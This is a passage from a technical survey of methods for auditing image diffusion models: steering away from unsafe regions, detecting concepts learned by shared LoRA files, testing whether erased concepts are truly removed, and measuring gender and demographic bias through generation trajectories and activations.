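An operator can also redirect a run and let it finish. *Detect-and-Guide* first locates the unsafe region with an attention map. The encoding of "nude person" produced a map that spread into the background and highlighted a cat, so Li, Zhang and colleagues adjusted the encoding on eight generated images, five unsafe and three safe, until its map matched the outlines of the nude areas. During generation, the adjusted encoding is used to map the image but does not influence it, much like the extra tokens in ConceptAttention.

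The sampler then steers away from the unsafe content in the flagged region:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\varnothing+w\big[(\epsilon_c-\epsilon_\varnothing)-S\,M\,(\epsilon_u-\epsilon_\varnothing)\big].$$

Here $\epsilon_\varnothing$, $\epsilon_c$ and $\epsilon_u$ are the noise predictions for an empty prompt, the user's prompt and a description of the unsafe content. $M$ is 0 outside the flagged region, so ordinary guidance applies there. $S$ sets the strength of the correction and grows with the size of the region and the values in the map.

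*Detect-and-Guide* reduced the number of exposed body parts from 1,070 to 86 on the 931 sexual prompts. Pictures for harmless captions matched their prompts as well as before, scoring 0.72 compared with 0.70 for the original model. One method that retrained the model left no exposed body parts, but its score on harmless captions fell to 0.42. *Detect-and-Guide* was less effective against prompts designed to defeat safeguards, with 12% and 22% of the original detections remaining in two tests.

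These counts measure the whole system, so they don't give the detector's own true and false positive rates. In some of the remaining 86 cases, the map may have missed a region, and in others the steering may have been too weak. Li, Zhang and colleagues describe a failure in which the prompt triggers a memorized unsafe image. The image then settles within the first five steps, and later guidance has little effect. This fits the earlier account of memorization.

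### Has this model learned a named concept?

A service can monitor its own generator at every step, but people also share modified models that anyone can download. They usually share a LoRA, a small file of weight changes that adds a subject or style to a standard model. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, a LoRA may take up 25 megabytes, compared with about 5 gigabytes for the model itself. In *What Lurks Within?*, Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) counted 100,200 of these files on Civitai, a popular sharing site, and found that most didn't list the words that trigger the new content.

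Without those words, a platform can easily miss a concept by generating test images. PAIA, the method that Yuan and colleagues propose, starts instead from about ten example pictures of the concept, such as photographs of one celebrity. It adds noise to them and asks both the modified network $\theta'$ and the base network $\theta$ to predict that noise:

$$\Delta_t=\mathbb E\Big[\big\|\epsilon_{\theta'}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2-\big\|\epsilon_{\theta}(x_t,t,c)-\epsilon\big\|^2\Big].$$

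If training on the celebrity made the modified network better at removing noise from pictures of the celebrity's face, $\Delta_t$ is lower for those pictures than for pictures of other people. PAIA estimates the usual range of $\Delta_t$ from a hundred or more unrelated pictures, then flags the concept if its $\Delta_t$ values fall outside that range.

The auditor doesn't know the trigger words, which makes it hard to choose the prompt $c$. The noisier half of the process carries the most information about the concept, but it also depends most on the prompt. For that half, PAIA restores the base model's cross-attention weights in the modified network, so that only changes in the other layers affect the result. For the less noisy half, it uses all the modified weights. A captioning model supplies a substitute prompt, which worked almost as well as the original.

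Yuan and colleagues built 320 models, covering celebrities and cartoon characters, and collected 690 from Civitai. On their own models with ordinary trigger words, PAIA was 92% accurate. The best method that searched for a prompt and then classified the resulting pictures was 75% accurate for celebrities and 77% for cartoons. On the Civitai models, PAIA's accuracy ranged from 93% for film subjects to 97% for cartoons.

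The reported speedup of 18 to 40 times applies only if the auditor has already processed the unrelated pictures for that model. PAIA took about 54 seconds per concept in that case and 483 seconds otherwise. Prompt searches for the celebrity models took between 933 and 2,010 seconds, so an auditor checking a model for just one celebrity would finish two to four times faster with PAIA.

More importantly, the auditor has to name the concept and supply pictures of it. PAIA can test whether a model has learned a particular actor's face, but it can't produce a list of what the model has learned. Checking a long list of names doesn't solve this problem, because most of the alarms would be false. The Civitai results imply false positive rates of about 3% to 8%. If a platform checked a model for 1,000 concepts with a 5% false positive rate, and the model had learned one of them, the platform would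 get about 50 false alarms for one real case. Many of the errors involved closely related subjects, such as characters from the same film, so the false alarms would probably cluster around lookalikes.

A negative result can also mislead, because PAIA measures what the modification added. If the base model could already draw the actor, further training may hardly change the error, so the auditor would find nothing unusual even though the model draws the actor well.

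PAIA does offer some evidence about hidden triggers. In 60 of the models, Yuan and colleagues tied the concept to a trigger word unrelated to its name. PAIA was 94% accurate for celebrities and 92% for cartoons, about the same as before. It detects what the trigger produces but doesn't identify the trigger, so the auditor still has to suspect the right concept. None of these models was trained to escape detection, a harder case that Yuan and colleagues leave to future work.

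### Is an erased concept gone?

Developers can try to erase an unwanted concept by changing the model's weights. They usually check the result by prompting for the concept and looking at the pictures. If a prompt for a church produces a meadow, the change may have removed the model's ability to generate churches, or it may only have stopped that prompt from triggering it. Kowalczuk and colleagues found the latter with memorized training images, many of which could still be generated after pruning.

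Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, call these possibilities removal and avoidance. They tested seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with ten kinds of object and three artists' styles. Their tests fall into four families:

- Input searches look for some other input that brings the concept back.
- Context tests supply part of a picture, or a picture that the original model has begun, and let the edited model complete it.
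- Noise tests add extra randomness during generation, so that a run can reach pictures it would otherwise avoid.
- Tracing tests follow what the model draws in place of the concept as the erasure gets stronger.

The table gives the share of images in which a classifier recognized the erased concept. For the half-finished pictures, the original model ran the first 10 of 50 steps. The last column gives the share of images of other concepts that the classifier recognized, and higher is better.

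| Erasure method | Plain prompt | Input search | Half-finished picture | Added noise | Other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1% | 1% | 3% | 3% | 52% |
| STEREO | 0% | 6% | 21% | 1% | 53% |
| Task Vector | 2% | 6% | 6% | 11% | 60% |
| ESD-u | 1% | 32% | 37% | 28% | 70% |
| RECE | 4% | 58% | 45% | 13% | 72% |
| ESD-x | 4% | 66% | 55% | 31% | 71% |
| UCE | 4% | 71% | 62% | 22% | 75% |

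All seven methods worked when tested with plain prompts, but their results differed sharply on the other tests. UCE and ESD-x, which change only the cross-attention layers, mostly taught the model to avoid the concept. Gradient ascent, which trains the model to do worse on pictures of the concept, held up best.

No single test would have been enough. STEREO did best under added noise, but the concept came back in a fifth of the half-finished pictures. RECE's results depended on the search method. The search in the table succeeded in 58% of cases and a different one in only 7%, so an auditor who had run only the second would have thought RECE fairly thorough.

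The methods that removed concepts most strongly also did the most damage to images of other concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognized only 52% of pictures of other concepts, compared with 75% after UCE. Some of the apparent removal may therefore be a general loss of the ability to generate recognizable images.

Success in these tests can also have causes other than hidden knowledge. A picture's layout has usually formed after 10 of 50 steps, so the original model may already have drawn most of the church. STEREO's rate rose from 3% to 21% when the original model ran ten steps instead of five, and part of that rise probably came from the original model's work. In another context test, the edited models filled in a hidden part of a real picture. The classifier recognized the concept in 62% to 69% of the results, but it saw the whole picture, including the part that had not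 been hidden.

A model trained without any images of churches would be a useful control. If it also completed 20% of the half-finished churches, STEREO's result would not be evidence of leftover knowledge.

In the tracing test, gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce the same substitute each time, while the ESD methods produced varied images like those from an empty prompt. Lu and colleagues interpret a consistent substitute as a sign of removal, because the model is still guided toward the concept but generates the nearest thing it can. They acknowledge that avoidance can sometimes produce a consistent substitute too. They also didn't test abstract concepts such as violence, which matter more for safety than churches do.

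### Erasing with an autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders seem to offer a more direct check, since a developer can look for the concept's own features and switch them off. Cywiński and Deja (2025), in *SAeUron*, rank each feature $i$ at step $t$ by how much more active it is on pictures of the concept than on others:

$$\text{score}_i=\frac{\mu_i(\text{concept})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{concept})}-\frac{\mu_i(\text{others})}{\sum_j\mu_j(\text{others})},$$

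where $\mu_i$ is the feature's average activity. Dividing by the sum keeps features that are active on everything from dominating. During generation, whenever a top-scoring feature is more active than usual, SAeUron multiplies it by a negative number, which pushes the picture away from the concept. It needed about two features per object on average.

On a benchmark of 50 styles and 20 objects, this erasure method removed the chosen style from 97% of images and kept about 98% of the other styles and the objects recognizable. It did worse on objects, removing the chosen object from 84% of images, and only 77% of the images kept a recognizable style. Prompts designed to defeat the erasure had little effect.

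Cywiński and Deja trained their autoencoders on prompts for those same objects and styles, and the method did worse on concepts missing from those prompts. This seriously limits its use in safety work, because unsafe content is often left out of the training prompts on purpose.

SAeUron doesn't change the generator's weights, so it can't be evidence that the concept is gone. Anyone who runs the model without the autoencoder gets the original behaviour. Even with the autoencoder in place, the part of each activation that it fails to reconstruct passes unchanged to the next layer. If that part carries information about the concept, SAeUron doesn't remove it and its features don't show it.

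The results may not transfer well. *Concept Acupuncturist* (Xiahou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested SAeUron on nudity, Van Gogh's style, churches and parachutes. On Stable Diffusion 1.4, SAeUron removed 97% of the targets on average but badly distorted unrelated pictures. On SDXL-Turbo with four steps, it removed only 23%. Xiahou and colleagues were testing a rival method and may not have tuned SAeUron as carefully as its developers did.

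### Measuring erasure from the inside

*Concept Acupuncturist* makes the change in the model's weights. It uses an autoencoder to estimate what one attention block would output if the concept's features were suppressed, then trains the block to produce that output without the autoencoder. On SDXL-Turbo with one step, a classifier did not detect the target concept in 94% of images for nudity, 96% for Van Gogh, 84% for churches and 46% for parachutes. The Van Gogh figure was already 58% for the unedited model.

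Xiahou and colleagues argue that such classifiers often disagree with human viewers, and they add two internal scores. The Feature Overlap score compares the 20 most active features before and after erasure:

$$\text{FO}=\frac{(1-r_c)+r_{o}}{2}.$$

Here $r_c$ is the share of the top features that stay the same on prompts for the erased concept, and $r_o$ is the share that stay the same on other prompts. The Feature Activation Correlation score has the same form but replaces each share with the cosine similarity between average activations. Ideal erasure changes everything on prompts for the concept and nothing on other prompts, which gives a score of 1.

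An unedited model scores 0.5 because both shares are 1, but a model whose features have all changed, for every kind of prompt, also scores 0.5 because both shares are 0. UCE scored 0.57 and 0.53 on average. Xiahou and colleagues take this to mean that UCE did little to either kind of content, but the same scores would result if it had disrupted both. Reporting the two shares separately would show which happened.

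Scores can be high even when the generator still draws the concept. *Concept Acupuncturist* scored 0.85 and 0.95 for parachutes, yet the generator still drew a parachute in more than half of the images. A Feature Overlap score of 0.85 could mean, for example, that 14 of the 20 top features for parachutes had changed and none of the others had.

The scores don't predict resistance to determined users either. ConceptPrune, which switches off neurons, averaged only 0.58 and 0.60, yet on prompts intended to bring back nudity it failed in about 3% of cases on average, while *Concept Acupuncturist* failed in about 9%.

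The scores are also somewhat circular. *Concept Acupuncturist* trains a block to change certain autoencoder features, and the scores then measure whether autoencoder features changed in that block. Xiahou and colleagues warn that the scores may favour methods like theirs, and they present the scores as a diagnostic aid, not a replacement for looking at images. An autoencoder trained separately on a different layer would give a more independent check.

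### Why a failed search can't prove absence

If any input produces an image of a church, the model can still draw one. An auditor would have to rule out every prompt, every starting noise and every other way of running the model to prove that the ability is gone.

Internal tests have this problem too. Suppose a network draws a church whenever either of two numbers in a layer is large, and ordinary prompts raise only the first. Holding the first number at zero stops ordinary prompts from producing churches. A feature or probe based on those prompts will then detect nothing, but an input that raises the second number will still produce a church. Training a new probe on the edited model doesn't help if the auditor has no inputs that raise the second number, because the probe would have no examples to learn from.

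A failed search can still count as evidence, and its weight depends on how often the search succeeds when the concept is there. Suppose an auditor thinks it equally likely that an edited model has kept or lost a concept, and uses a test that finds 80% of the concepts that remain and never raises a false alarm. After one failed test, the chance that the concept remains falls from 50% to 17%:

$$\frac{0.5\times0.2}{0.5\times0.2+0.5}\approx0.17 .$$

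A second test with the same success rate would lower it to about 4%, but only if the two tests fail independently. Two input searches that start from similar prompts may well miss the same things, in which case the second failure adds almost no evidence.

The 80% in this example is invented, and auditors don't yet have a measured figure to replace it. Lu and colleagues show which tests bring back a concept most often, but nobody knows independently which of the edited models still contained it. To measure a test's success rate, researchers could train a model to generate an invented creature that appears nowhere in its original training data, then hide the creature behind a known trigger that ordinary prompts don't activate. Because they would know the creature was still there, they could count how often each test found it. Running the same tests on the model from before it was trained on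 the creature would show how often they raise false alarms. The measured rate would apply only to concepts hidden in similar ways, so a developer who hid one differently could still pass.

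## Can generation paths show unfair treatment of groups?

A generator can treat groups of people unfairly even when its images are safe, original and well drawn. It might draw nearly every lawyer as a man, or reconstruct medical scans less accurately for older patients than for younger ones. Researchers have looked for such patterns in generators' trajectories and activations, which can help predict what the finished images will show. Changing these trajectories or activations can also change the balance between groups. But a difference between two groups' paths doesn't establish that the generator treats either group unfairly.

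### Skewed pictures and unequal errors

Audits of generated people usually measure representation, such as the share of lawyers who look like men. The people don't exist, so no single picture can get a person's gender wrong. The auditor instead has to choose a reference distribution to compare the pictures with. Suppose 70% of a generator's lawyers look like men, compared with 60% of real lawyers and 75% of the lawyers in its training images. That share is 20 points above an even split, 10 points above the profession, and 5 points below the training data.

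In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) warn that claims of "bias amplification" don't always use the training data as their baseline. They cite a comparison of Stable Diffusion with its training data in which the model seemed to exaggerate gender stereotypes, largely because the training captions were detailed while the test prompts were short and gender-neutral.

A medical image generator can make errors when it reconstructs a patient's scan. Measuring those errors requires an independent reference, such as an expert's tracing of the blood vessels. Equal vessel coverage across groups would be the wrong target, because the groups can differ. Suppose vessels cover 40% of the scan in younger patients and 35% in older ones, but the generated images show 40% and 38%. The groups then look more alike than they are, and all of the error is in the older patients' images.

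Rare features pose a further problem for a hospital that shares synthetic scans in place of real ones. Dombrowski and Kainz (2026), in *A Data-Interventional Framework for Auditing Privacy and Fairness in Generative Medical Imaging*, added artificial marks to a few training images. The generators either never reproduced a mark or did so only by copying the whole training image that contained it. A rare group could therefore appear at the right rate in synthetic data only because the generator keeps copying images of a few of its members, and an auditor who just counted images would miss this.

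### A small model that stands in for the generator

Rahman and colleagues use trajectories to reduce the computation needed for a representation audit, which tests whether Stable Diffusion 1.5 draws men and women equally often at different guidance scales. Testing this directly requires finishing many images at every scale.

They first run the generator for 50 steps, decode the latent after each step, and use CLIP to compare the result with a masculine and a feminine description. This turns each run into a sequence of scores between 0 (feminine) and 1 (masculine). A small transformer, the surrogate, then learns to continue such sequences. It receives up to 25 earlier scores, their positions in the run and the guidance scale, and predicts the next change:

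$$a_{t-1}=a_t+\tfrac{1}{10}\,y_t,\qquad y_t\sim\mathcal N(\mu_t,\sigma_t^2).$$

Here $a_t$ is the rescaled score at step $t$, and the transformer outputs the mean $\mu_t$ and the variance $\sigma_t^2$. The surrogate can produce a whole sequence of scores from the score of the initial noise, without generating an image. Rahman and colleagues trained it on six guidance scales from 0 to 9 and tested it on eight others from 2 to 20.

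The surrogate can estimate the effect of changing the guidance scale because the auditor sets the scale, and nothing else in the run influences it. The final scores of runs observed at scale 8 therefore have the same distribution as they would if someone set the scale to 8. The surrogate may be wrong about the effect of altering a half-finished image to raise its intermediate score, because two half-finished images with the same score can differ in many ways that affect the outcome.

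For each prompt, the audit takes the largest fairness gap found at any of the guidance scales, with an even split as the reference, and puts the margin of error $\varepsilon_N$ around it. With 1,000 samples per scale, eight scales and a 10% accepted chance of error, this margin is about 0.05. Rahman and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.10. They also audited StayFair, a method that adjusts the guidance to even out groups:

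| Prompt | Gap, standard model | Gap, with StayFair | Verdict on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 0.367 to 0.468 | 0.162 to 0.263 | Violated |
| Librarian | 0.405 to 0.506 | 0.338 to 0.439 | Violated |
| Scientist | 0.068 to 0.168 | 0.041 to 0.142 | Inconclusive |

The standard model's images of lawyers scored as strongly masculine and its images of librarians as strongly feminine. StayFair roughly halved the gap for lawyers but made only a modest difference for librarians.

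### How far can the surrogate be trusted?

These intervals cover only the error from drawing a limited number of samples from the surrogate. Drawing a million samples per scale would shrink the margin to 0.0016, but the auditor would learn nothing more about Stable Diffusion.

Rahman and colleagues checked the surrogate by comparing its final scores with those of 200 real runs for each prompt and scale. They used the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one distribution would have to move to match the other. It ranged from 0.010 to 0.093. The averages of two distributions can't differ by more than this distance, so at worst the surrogate's average could be off by nearly the whole tolerance.

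The violations for the standard model would still hold with an error of that size. Subtracting 0.093 from the lower end of the lawyer interval leaves 0.274, far above 0.10. For StayFair's lawyers, the same subtraction leaves 0.069, which would make the result inconclusive. The largest distance for the lawyer prompt was 0.056, and subtracting that instead leaves 0.106, just enough to keep the verdict. These distances come from the standard model, so the error for StayFair could be larger or smaller.

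Some of the measured distance is due to chance, since two sets of 200 real images would also differ. In 18 of 24 comparisons, the distance was no larger than the 95th percentile of the differences between resampled sets of real scores. This is reassuring, but with only 200 runs the test could easily miss an error of a few hundredths. In the worst result, for the scientist prompt at guidance scale 20, the distance was 1.6 times the 95th percentile. That scale is more than twice the highest used to train the surrogate, and the scientist prompt also has the gap closest to the tolerance.

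The surrogate was 19.4 times faster than a full run, taking 0.259 seconds per sample instead of 5.035. This comparison leaves out the full runs needed to build and test the surrogate. For each prompt, Rahman and colleagues generated 6,000 full runs at the training scales and 1,600 more for testing, while a direct audit of eight scales with 1,000 images each takes 8,000. The surrogate therefore saves almost no time in a single audit of this size, though it could save more if the auditor went on to check many more scales.

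An auditor could also use the 6,000 runs to audit the six training scales directly, with a margin of about 0.049 and no surrogate error. To estimate the gap at scales in between, the auditor could draw a smooth curve through the six average final scores, without using any intermediate images. Rahman and colleagues compared surrogates that use different numbers of earlier steps, but they didn't test this simpler method, so their results don't show whether the trajectories made the audit more accurate.

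### What does the gender score measure?

The audit also depends on CLIP, which may be unreliable early in a run, when the decoded latent is mostly noise and unlike the pictures CLIP learned from. Even a classifier trained on noisy images struggles with heavy noise. Khilar (2026), in *When Does a Diffusion Model Decide What to Draw?*, trained one to sort small pictures into ten classes, such as horses and trucks. Its accuracy fell from 85% on nearly clean images to 34% on very noisy ones. Scoring the predicted clean image instead would remove much of the noise, but early in a run that prediction is an average over many possible people, so its score wouldn't describe any one of them.

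The audit can still work when intermediate scores are poor, because the surrogate uses them only to predict the final score. But such scores make it risky to say that a run "became masculine" at a particular step. Rahman and colleagues compared pairs of runs whose scores differed by less than 0.005 after 15 of the 50 steps. The final scores of some of these pairs differed by nearly the full range from 0 to 1.

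An average final score of 0.5 is also ambiguous, since it could mean that half the images show men and half show women, or that CLIP scores every image near 0.5. The scientist prompt asks for a lab coat and goggles, which may hide some of the features CLIP uses, so an average near 0.5 might partly reflect uncertain classifications. Publishing the whole distribution of final scores, as Rahman and colleagues do, helps distinguish these cases.

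Classification errors can also shift the average. Suppose a classifier labels 10% of images of women as men and 2% of images of men as women. For a perfectly even set of images, it would report

$$0.5\times0.98+0.5\times0.10=0.54$$

as the share of men. That uses up 0.04 of a tolerance of 0.10 before the generator has shown any skew. The error could also vary by profession if the classifier associates a lab coat or a bookshelf with one gender. An auditor could estimate it by asking people to label a sample of images for each prompt.

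A score that runs from feminine to masculine can't represent people who are neither. It also measures only how CLIP rates a face's appearance, since an invented lawyer has no gender identity to check. The table therefore shows that one classifier rates the lawyers as too masculine compared with an even split. That can still be a useful finding about stereotypes, but it doesn't cover every way the pictures might be unfair to people.

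### The sampler can change the balance

Settings other than guidance can also change how often a group appears. Roos and colleagues measured bias as the share of images that match a correlation in the training data, such as male surgeons and female nurses. They kept each trained network fixed and varied the guidance, the number and type of steps, and the amount of fresh noise. They expected fresh noise to help a run reach rarer kinds of image, and strong guidance to push it towards typical ones. In tests on coloured digits, faces and Stable Diffusion, changing these settings could reduce or amplify the bias.

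Khilar found a similar effect with EDM, a diffusion model trained on the same ten classes of small pictures. The model generated some classes too often and others too rarely, and a coarse 256-step sampler roughly doubled this imbalance compared with more careful sampling of the same network. The classes were animals and vehicles, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about images of people. But the result shows that the sampler can cause part of what is called "the model's bias", and that a run with hundreds of steps can still be inaccurate.

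An audit result therefore applies to a network together with the sampler that produced the images. If a provider passes an audit at 50 sampling steps and then switches to 10 to save money, the auditor needs to test the 10-step version too.

### Two groups that agree at 40 steps and differ at 5

Raghavan, Singh and Madabhushi (2026), in *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models*, make the same argument for medical imaging, where the concern is unequal error. For a sampler $s$ and a group $g$, let $R_g(s)$ be the average error against an independent clinical reference. The gap between groups $a$ and $b$, and its change from a reference sampler $s_0$, are

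$$D(s)=R_b(s)-R_a(s),\qquad \Delta D=D(s)-D(s_0).$$

Suppose both groups have an error rate of 2% with the slow sampler, and the fast one raises it to 3% for group $a$ and 6% for group $b$. The gap grows from 0 to 3 percentage points. An auditor should report both error rates as well as the gap, because a sampler with a 6% error rate for both groups would have no gap but would be worse for all patients than the slow sampler.

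$R_g$ also adjusts for relevant differences between the groups, such as disease severity or the scanner used. Raghavan and colleagues point out that adjusting for the wrong factor can hide a disparity. If one group gets worse reconstructions because its hospitals have older scanners, adjusting for the scanner could hide that problem.

They use a simple mathematical example to prove that equal results under one sampler don't guarantee equal results under another. Each group's "image" is a single number $x$ that starts at 0. With $\tau$ running from 0 at the start of generation to 1 at the end, it follows

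$$\frac{dx}{d\tau}=g\,K\,h(\tau),\qquad h(\tau)=1-2\tau+\frac{240}{119}\Big(\tau^2-\frac13\Big).$$

One group has $g=0$, so its number stays at 0, while the other has $g=1$, so its number moves away from 0 and comes back. Both parts of $h$ average exactly zero between $\tau=0$ and $\tau=1$, so with infinitely small steps both groups end at 0.

A sampler with five equal steps uses the slope only at $\tau=0$, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. At those points, $1-2\tau$ averages 0.2 and $\tau^2$ averages 0.24. With $K=1$, the second group therefore ends at

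$$0.2+\frac{240}{119}\Big(0.24-\frac13\Big)\approx0.0118 .$$

With 40 steps, the two parts average 0.025 and −0.025, so they cancel and both groups end at 0 again. For $k$ steps, the difference is

$$K\,\frac{40-k}{119\,k^2}.$$

The difference is exactly zero only at 40 steps. At 80 steps, it is about −0.00005. An auditor who tested only the 40-step sampler would find no difference, and the equations would stay the same if the provider then switched to five steps.

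The value 0.0118 has no practical meaning, because it would be 1.18 with $K=100$. Raghavan and colleagues built the example so that the errors cancel at one step count, and they don't suggest that real generators often behave this way. The example rules out a general guarantee, but only measurements can show how large the differences are in practice.

### What 16 seeds can't establish

Raghavan and colleagues also tried the comparison on a trained flow model that generates images for a chosen age group. They used 16 random seeds, with the same weights and starting noise for each sampler, and took two measurements from every image. These are the differences between the two age conditions:

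| Measurement | 40 steps | 5 steps | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biomarker A | 0.0201 | 0.0328 | 63% larger |
| Biomarker B | 0.0778 | 0.0484 | 38% smaller |

Using fewer steps widened the gap between age groups on one measurement and narrowed it on the other. With ten steps, placing more of them early in the run brought biomarker A closer to its 40-step value than placing more of them late.

The researchers rightly say that none of this establishes unfairness. The age groups may really differ, so a larger or smaller difference between them could be more accurate. The 40-step result is only a numerical reference, and there was no independent measurement to show which sampler was right. The clinical definitions and units of the two biomarkers weren't available either.

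The 16 seeds are also repeated draws from one generator, not 16 patients. Adding seeds would give a more precise estimate of how this generator behaves, but not of how its errors vary between patients. The study reports small p-values, including 0.0007 for the change in biomarker A, but the individual measurements needed to check them weren't available. Even if they are correct, they are evidence of a change in the generated images, not of an error about any patient.

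### Different paths can end in the same place

The groups' paths can also differ when their results are the same. In another example from Raghavan and colleagues, one group's number stays at 0 and the other's follows $x=K\tau(1-\tau)$. The numbers differ by $K/4$ halfway through the run, but both end at 0. If people use only the finished image, this difference affects nobody. It could matter if other software edited the half-finished state, or if a developer used such states to train a faster model.

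Raghavan and colleagues note that summary measures of a path, such as its length or "energy" (a measure based on squared speed), can change with how the sampler divides up time, even when the finished images stay the same. This also makes it hard for an auditor to interpret a finding that one group's paths are longer or use more energy.

Khilar tested this on real networks by pausing 320 runs at 12 noise levels and restarting each paused image 12 times with fresh noise, for 46,080 restarts in total. Khilar counted a class as settled once at least 11 of the 12 restarts agreed with the original outcome and kept agreeing at all lower noise levels. The choice between vehicle and animal settled at about twice the noise level of the choice between particular animals.

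To compare EDM with its training data, Khilar used a measure that takes less compute: the noise level at which a classifier's scores for two classes split into separate clusters. This level differed between EDM and its data. Wrong class proportions can cause such a difference without any separate fault in how the model makes decisions, because the more common class's cluster tends to appear before the rarer one's. After Khilar reweighted the data to have the same proportions as EDM's output, the timings matched about as closely as those of two halves of the data. For this model, then, the timing revealed no fault beyond the wrong proportions, which counting finished images would have shown.

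An older model, DDPM, gave a different result. It settled on classes about 20% too late, and wrong class proportions didn't explain the delay. A path can therefore reveal an error that a count of finished images would miss, but this result doesn't show whether the delay made any picture worse. An auditor who finds that women's faces settle later than men's should first check whether the generator produces fewer women, and then whether any remaining delay affects the finished images.

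### Features that control perceived gender

Some researchers look for the cause of skewed representation in the activations. Shi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dissecting and Mitigating Diffusion Bias via Mechanistic Interpretability*, present DiffLens, which trains a sparse autoencoder on the middle layer of a generator. A small classifier learns to predict gender, age or race from that layer, and DiffLens ranks each feature by how much it contributes to the prediction:

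$$S_i=(s_i-s'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(s'+u(s-s')\big)}{\partial s_i}\,du .$$

Here $s_i$ is the feature's strength, $s'$ is a baseline such as zero, and $F$ is the classifier's probability for a group. The integral averages the gradient between the baseline and the actual activations, much as Yamamoto and colleagues did when they searched for components. DiffLens then strengthens the top 30 or so features while the generator runs.

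Shi and colleagues tested it on P2, a generator of celebrity faces that takes no prompt, and on Stable Diffusion with four occupations. Their bias measure is the distance between the average group probabilities and an even split. For two groups with shares $p$ and $1-p$ it equals $\sqrt2\,|p-\tfrac12|$, so 0.564 corresponds to about 90% against 10%:

| Attribute | P2, before | P2, after | Stable Diffusion, before | Stable Diffusion, after |
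|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2 groups) | 0.226 | 0.002 | 0.564 | 0.046 |
| Age (3 groups) | 0.592 | 0.401 | 0.752 | 0.049 |
| Race (4 groups) | 0.718 | 0.447 | 0.558 | 0.401 |

DiffLens nearly balanced gender in both generators. It worked less well for race, and Shi and colleagues say certain racial features are hard to identify. An even split isn't always a sensible target, since splitting evenly by age would make a third of the firefighters in generated images old.

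The balanced results are good evidence that these features can control how a face looks, but weaker evidence that they caused the original imbalance. For attributes with more than two groups, DiffLens picks one group at random with equal probability for each batch of images and strengthens that group's features. This can produce balance whatever caused the original imbalance. A better test of the cause would hold the features at a neutral value and check whether the imbalance disappeared.

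Results from simpler methods support this caution. On P2, adding a learned direction to the same layer, without an autoencoder, reduced the gender distance to 0.003 and scored slightly better on image quality. On Stable Diffusion, that method reduced the distance only to 0.408, so the autoencoder seems much more useful there. For race on Stable Diffusion, another method that learns directions without an autoencoder reached 0.175, a much smaller distance than DiffLens achieved.

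What individual features do helps explain the side effects. Shi and colleagues found gender features for short hair and moustaches. A feature for turning the head to the side was linked to both age and gender, because it often appeared in images of older men. If DiffLens makes more faces look male by giving them short hair and moustaches, the gender balance measured by the classifier improves, but the pictures may become more stereotyped. Edits towards Black faces often changed the hairstyle as well.

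The standard image-quality score improved slightly in most cases at the strengths used for balancing, but Shi and colleagues report that quality declines when the edits are stronger. An auditor should therefore check hair, pose and clothing within each group as well as the number of images in it.

### Less overlap, nearly the same skew

In *BiasMap*, Chakraborty, Che and colleagues (2025) look for bias in attention maps. They generated 100 faces for each of 20 professions with Stable Diffusion 1.5, then computed one map for the profession and another for the word "gender", which was not in the prompt. They kept the most highlighted 30% of each map and measured the overlap as intersection over union. They interpret a large overlap as a sign that the generator ties the profession to gender.

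Two masks placed at random, each covering 30% of the picture, would overlap by about 0.18. The average for the standard model was 0.363. BiasMap can also adjust the latent at each step to reduce the overlap. Chakraborty and colleagues compared this with FairDiffusion, which adds alternating groups to the prompt. Gender skew here is the difference between the share of men and the share of women, averaged over professions:

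| Method | Gender skew | Overlap of maps |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.59 | 0.363 |
| FairDiffusion | 0.14 | 0.393 |
| BiasMap | 0.48 | 0.215 |
| Both together | 0.16 | 0.189 |

BiasMap cut the overlap by 41%, almost to the level expected by chance, but the skew fell only from 0.59 to 0.48. FairDiffusion removed most of the skew while the overlap rose slightly. An auditor who used overlap as a substitute for counting people would have chosen the wrong method. Chakraborty and colleagues acknowledge that BiasMap can't guarantee fair proportions and recommend combining it with a method that can.

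They conclude that balanced pictures can hide bias inside the network. That is possible, but the overlap may reflect something other than bias. The prompt is for "the face of" a person with a given profession, so the maps for both profession and gender would probably highlight the face anyway. In their results, journalists had almost no gender skew (0.02) but an overlap of 0.434, while firefighters had a skew of 0.98 and an overlap of only 0.353. Across all 20 professions, the correlation between overlap and skew is about −0.3, which is too weak with so few professions to distinguish from zero.

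To validate the measure, the researchers compared the map for "race" with maps for other words. Maps for closely related words overlapped more with it, from 0.25 for "language" to 0.40 for "ethnicity". This suggests that overlap reflects how related two words are, but doesn't show that it measures a stereotype. To establish hidden bias, researchers would need to show that overlap predicts a harm that isn't visible in the finished portraits, such as stereotyped results when users later edit them.

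Reducing the overlap also changes the images. In one example, BiasMap moved the map for "architect" away from the face and towards objects that suggest the profession. For the five professions tested, the distance between the edited images and the originals on a standard measure (FID) was about 43 at the default strength and over 100 at four times that strength. Some of the increase may reflect intended changes, but Chakraborty and colleagues treat it as a loss of quality and recommend the default strength.

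### Do paths add anything to finished images?

Raghavan and colleagues propose a direct test of whether trajectory data is worth collecting. A hospital would choose a task with an independent reference, such as tracing the vessels in retinal images, and run the same patients' images through a slow sampler and a faster one, keeping the model's weights fixed. The researchers would use experts' tracings to measure how much the faster sampler increased each patient's error, and would decide beforehand how large an increase matters clinically.

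They would then train two models to predict which patients suffer such an increase. One would receive only information from the finished images, and the other would also receive measurements from the trajectory. Both models would need to have similar capacity and be trained on the same patients. The researchers would compare them on patients neither model had seen.

The training and test sets should contain different patients, because a model trained on five runs from one patient could do well on a sixth by recognizing that patient's anatomy. The model without trajectory data should also be as strong as possible. The hospital might be able to generate a second image from another seed with the same computation it takes to record and analyse a trajectory, and disagreement between the two images could be just as good a warning.

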